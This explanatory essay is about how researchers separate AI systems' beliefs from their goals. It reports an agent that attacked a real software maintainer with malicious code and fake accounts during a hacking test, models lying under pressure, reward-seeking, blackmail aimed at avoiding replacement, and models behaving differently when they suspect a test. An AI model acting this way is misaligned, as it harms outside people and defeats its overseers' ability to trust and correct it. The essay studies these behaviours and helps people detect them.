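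A list of concepts would not be enough for a log of a model's beliefs. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its models that appeared with mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model wrote about the bridge obsessively. This may show that the model has a concept of the bridge, but not what it believes about it. Chalmers points out that "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" both activate the concepts of killing and of humans. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have begun to address this problem with probes that detect which concepts a model has put together, for instance that Greg lives in Italy rather than another country mentioned nearby.

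Knowing the complete proposition that a system represents would still not tell us its attitude, such as whether it believes the proposition or wants it to be true. A system that represents a war might believe that one has begun, or might be trying to start one. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs because they can label statements as true or false and assume that the model's beliefs mostly match the labels. Chalmers sees no obvious way to do the same for goals without independent information about the system's goals.

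## Experiments that separate beliefs from goals in AI systems

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. One agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, couldn't reach its target by the permitted routes and turned to a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and nobody suffered real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Across 122 runs with several models, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

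In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". It may have wanted to avoid hurting anyone real and wrongly believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Or it may have realised that the maintainer was real and wanted to finish its task badly enough to accept the harm. Either combination of belief and goal would lead to the attack. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute didn't yet know how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

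### Replaying the attack

One way to choose between the two explanations is to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically writes itself a summary to continue from. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the code and made up to 16 edits to it, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions so that it couldn't affect anyone. Separately, they stopped it at the same point and asked it about the maintainer.

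With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other models tested also often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

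Mythos 5's answers don't show that it knew what it was doing and accepted the harm when it attacked, because the runs that answered the question were not the runs that attacked. The question prompts a model to consider the maintainer, which it may never do while working on its task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Hempel allowed for this possibility when he described agents who overlook something they believe, like the commuter who forgets the forecast.

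There is also evidence that the model's goal influenced its belief. Asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that he must be simulated because his project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that he was simulated. Mythos 5 also said he was simulated more often as its attack went on, though an AI grader judged that the new information was evidence against this in 18 of 25 runs and evidence for it in only one.

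The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". It makes the experiment harder to interpret, because changing the evidence is a good way to change a belief only if the belief follows the evidence. The replay also really was a simulation, so a model that said so would have been right. In only 9% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning whether the results of its actions were simulated, but models don't write down everything that affects what they do.

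Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. It reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That description doesn't settle what Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer, since the model knew its accounts were fake whether or not he was real.

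XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software index during a test. Mythos 5 had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. In July, Anthropic explained such attacks by saying its models believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude said.

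By then Anthropic had replayed parts of this incident too.

| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the internet was real | said that the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time either way |
| A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet | never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
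| A reminder of what was in scope, just before it acted | stopped 90% of the time |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | stopped 40% of the time |

The second row counts against the idea that Mythos 5 would do anything to finish its task, because a plain enough statement stopped it. But the last two rows don't fit the idea that it had a steady concern for staying in scope. Its behaviour depended on what it had just read and done, as well as on anything we could call its beliefs and goals.

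Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said that the system was real after only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise these signs, at least when nothing depended on its answer.

### Holding the goal steady to read the belief

The researchers took Mythos 5's answers to direct questions as evidence of its beliefs. They assumed that the model aimed to tell the truth, as Hempel did with his honest speaker. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) rely on the same assumption in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether language models lie.

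Suppose the question is whether a music festival cheated its customers. The researchers first ask the model neutrally, in several different ways. If its answers agree, they treat them as its belief. They then tell the model that it works for the festival's press office and have a worried customer ask it the question. If it now contradicts its earlier answers, they count this as a lie, but they don't count a refusal or an evasive reply.

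Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs is a better test of honesty than comparing them with the facts. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so whoever is asking, is wrong but honest. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples and found that many lied between 20% and 60% of the time. None was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Larger models tended to be more accurate but not more honest. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

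The researchers assume that the model aims to answer truthfully when it isn't under pressure, and infer its belief from that answer. They then use the belief to infer that the model's goal changed when it had a reason to lie. However, a model that always tries to give the answer its questioner seems to want could produce the same results. Its answers without pressure would show what it thinks people expect to hear, which is usually, but not necessarily, the truth. Asking the question in several ways wouldn't expose such a model, because it could give the expected answer each time.

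When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. When the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, it did so 27% of the time. Someone who asked only the first question would have seen no sign that the answer depended on who would read it. Even the second figure may understate how often the model believed harm was possible, since it may have doubted that the note was private.

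The answers given under pressure are also ambiguous. A model in the press office scenario may take its instructions as a request to write a part, as a novelist writes lines for a swindler. It would then write a false sentence without trying to make anyone believe it. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive, so this sentence wouldn't be a lie, even though a lying model would write the same words.

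### Fixing the belief to read the goal

Researchers can also try to control what a model believes and infer its goal from what it does. In *reinforcement learning*, a grader (often another program) scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its users want, or it might learn to seek high scores, which is a goal researchers worry about. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users want.

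*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate a model's beliefs from its goals. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing certain steps in a program, to ordinary loops. If the model starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them and be trying to please the users. The researchers therefore make the model believe that the grader and the users prefer different things.

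| What the model believes | To please the grader, it writes | To please the user, it writes |
|---|---|---|
| the grader prefers comprehensions and the user prefers loops | comprehensions | loops |
| the grader prefers loops and the user prefers comprehensions | loops | comprehensions |

Comparing the two rows also controls for habit. A model that tends to write loops anyway will write them in both cases, so only a difference between the rows shows whom the model is trying to please.

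The experimenters applied the method to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more often with the grader. Because the versions came from the same run, this trend is evidence about how the training changed the model.

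Here researchers assume the belief and infer the goal. One rival explanation is that the later versions still had the goal of serving users but believed the grader was a better judge of what users needed. Another is that the goal stayed the same while the belief grew stronger. After more experience of being graded, a model might accept claims about graders more readily than claims about users, which could produce the same trend. To rule this out, researchers have to show that both beliefs took hold equally well at every stage.

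### How deeply implanted beliefs take hold

The researchers implanted the beliefs by *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training a model further on many invented documents, such as news stories, manuals or research papers, that treat a claim as true. The prompts given to the model afterwards don't contain the claim, so nothing in them suggests that someone is testing how the model responds to it.

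Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how far claims implanted in a model come to function like ordinary knowledge. They checked whether the model used an implanted claim in reasoning several steps removed from it, and whether it kept to the claim when it reasoned at length or was challenged. They also used probes to test whether the model represented the claim internally in the same way as things it already knew.

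Claims that the model only read in a prompt did badly on these tests. So did claims implanted by editing a few of the model's internal connections, the kind of change that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Synthetic documents often worked much better, but they were less successful with claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. A model might repeat such a claim but give it up under questioning, and probes could distinguish the claim from genuine knowledge.

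A claim about what a grader favors contradicts nothing so basic, so a model is more likely to believe it. There is also evidence that models act on such claims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents about 52 supposed quirks of the programs that score AI systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to cater to most of the quirks, and it began catering to some of the others as well, which it could have known about only from the documents. They could test for the belief this way because they had already trained the model to pursue high scores, whereas Højmark and colleagues have to rely on the belief to find out whether their model has that goal.

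### Inferring utilities from choices between descriptions

The third design uses choices, as Ramsey did, but replaces money and prizes with descriptions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders to allow for models that favour whichever option comes first.

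They then looked for utilities that would fit the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average *μ*(*x*), with a spread of *σ*(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ([*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are one unit apart and both spreads are 1, for example, the model chooses the better outcome about 76% of the time. An observer who sees how often it chooses each outcome over others can work backwards to the averages and spreads.

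Larger models were more coherent. They less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and their preferences among lotteries came closer to maximising expected utility. Some of their utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise this kind of result. They found that small changes in how researchers present questions can greatly change models' apparent preferences. Part of the problem is that a model has to choose between two groups even if it would otherwise rate their lives equally, so a slight tendency towards some word can look like a preference. Presenting the options in both orders corrects for a tendency to pick the first one, but not for a tendency to pick a particular word, such as "Japan".

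Mazeika and colleagues infer a model's preferences by assuming that it interprets the descriptions as they do. The inference also requires the model to assume the same circumstances as the researchers. Suppose a model values every life equally but treats each option as a piece of news, as Jeffrey's theory does. It assigns sick Americans a 90% chance of being saved anyway, and the one Japanese patient almost no chance. Because it already expects nine of ten Americans to be saved, the news that all ten were saved is only one life better than it expected. The news that the Japanese patient was saved is also about one life better. The model would be indifferent between the two options, and an observer would conclude that it values a Japanese life ten times as much as an American one.

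Those probabilities are far-fetched, but milder ones could still explain part of such a ratio. Researchers can specify that the patients would otherwise certainly die, but this helps only if the model understands that statement and takes it into account. Measuring the model's goals therefore depends on both its beliefs and its grasp of English. Larger models choose more coherently, but this doesn't remove the problem, since the man who didn't count drizzle as rain also chose consistently.

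### What a model does when it says "this is a test"

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the most capable models' bets rarely conflicted with their stated probabilities, but the gap between words and actions looks wider in long tasks. An internal research model at Anthropic broke into real companies' systems during a test. Anthropic then asked it whether it would go on if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said it would not in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it continued its task anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated or limiting what it did.

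A stated belief can also have opposite effects in different settings. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, and asked it to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and 6.5% of those where it called the situation a test. Mythos 5, by contrast, attacked while saying that its target was simulated.

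The difference makes sense if "test" meant different things in the two cases. In a hacking exercise, a model may think the simulated targets are there to be attacked. A model that thinks researchers are checking whether it behaves well has a reason to do so, if it wants to pass. An observer who recorded only that each model believed it was in a test would miss what made them act differently.

This matters for judging whether newer models are safer. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran several models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the challenge might be testing its alignment, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. The newer models may care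 more about the people they could harm, or they may care about passing and realise they are being tested.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the models' caution, while the institute says it can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it said, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It may have been willing to harm real people, or it may have thought there was nobody to harm.

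The problem persists in newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that this awareness influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can't answer that question. Højmark and colleagues suggest that implanting contrasting beliefs could help researchers study other traits that awareness of a test normally obscures. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that a certain kind of exercise always tests its conduct, and another on documents saying that it never does. If both copies left strangers alone, the wish to pass a test would be a less likely explanation for their behavior.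 The researchers would still have to establish that each copy believed what it had read.
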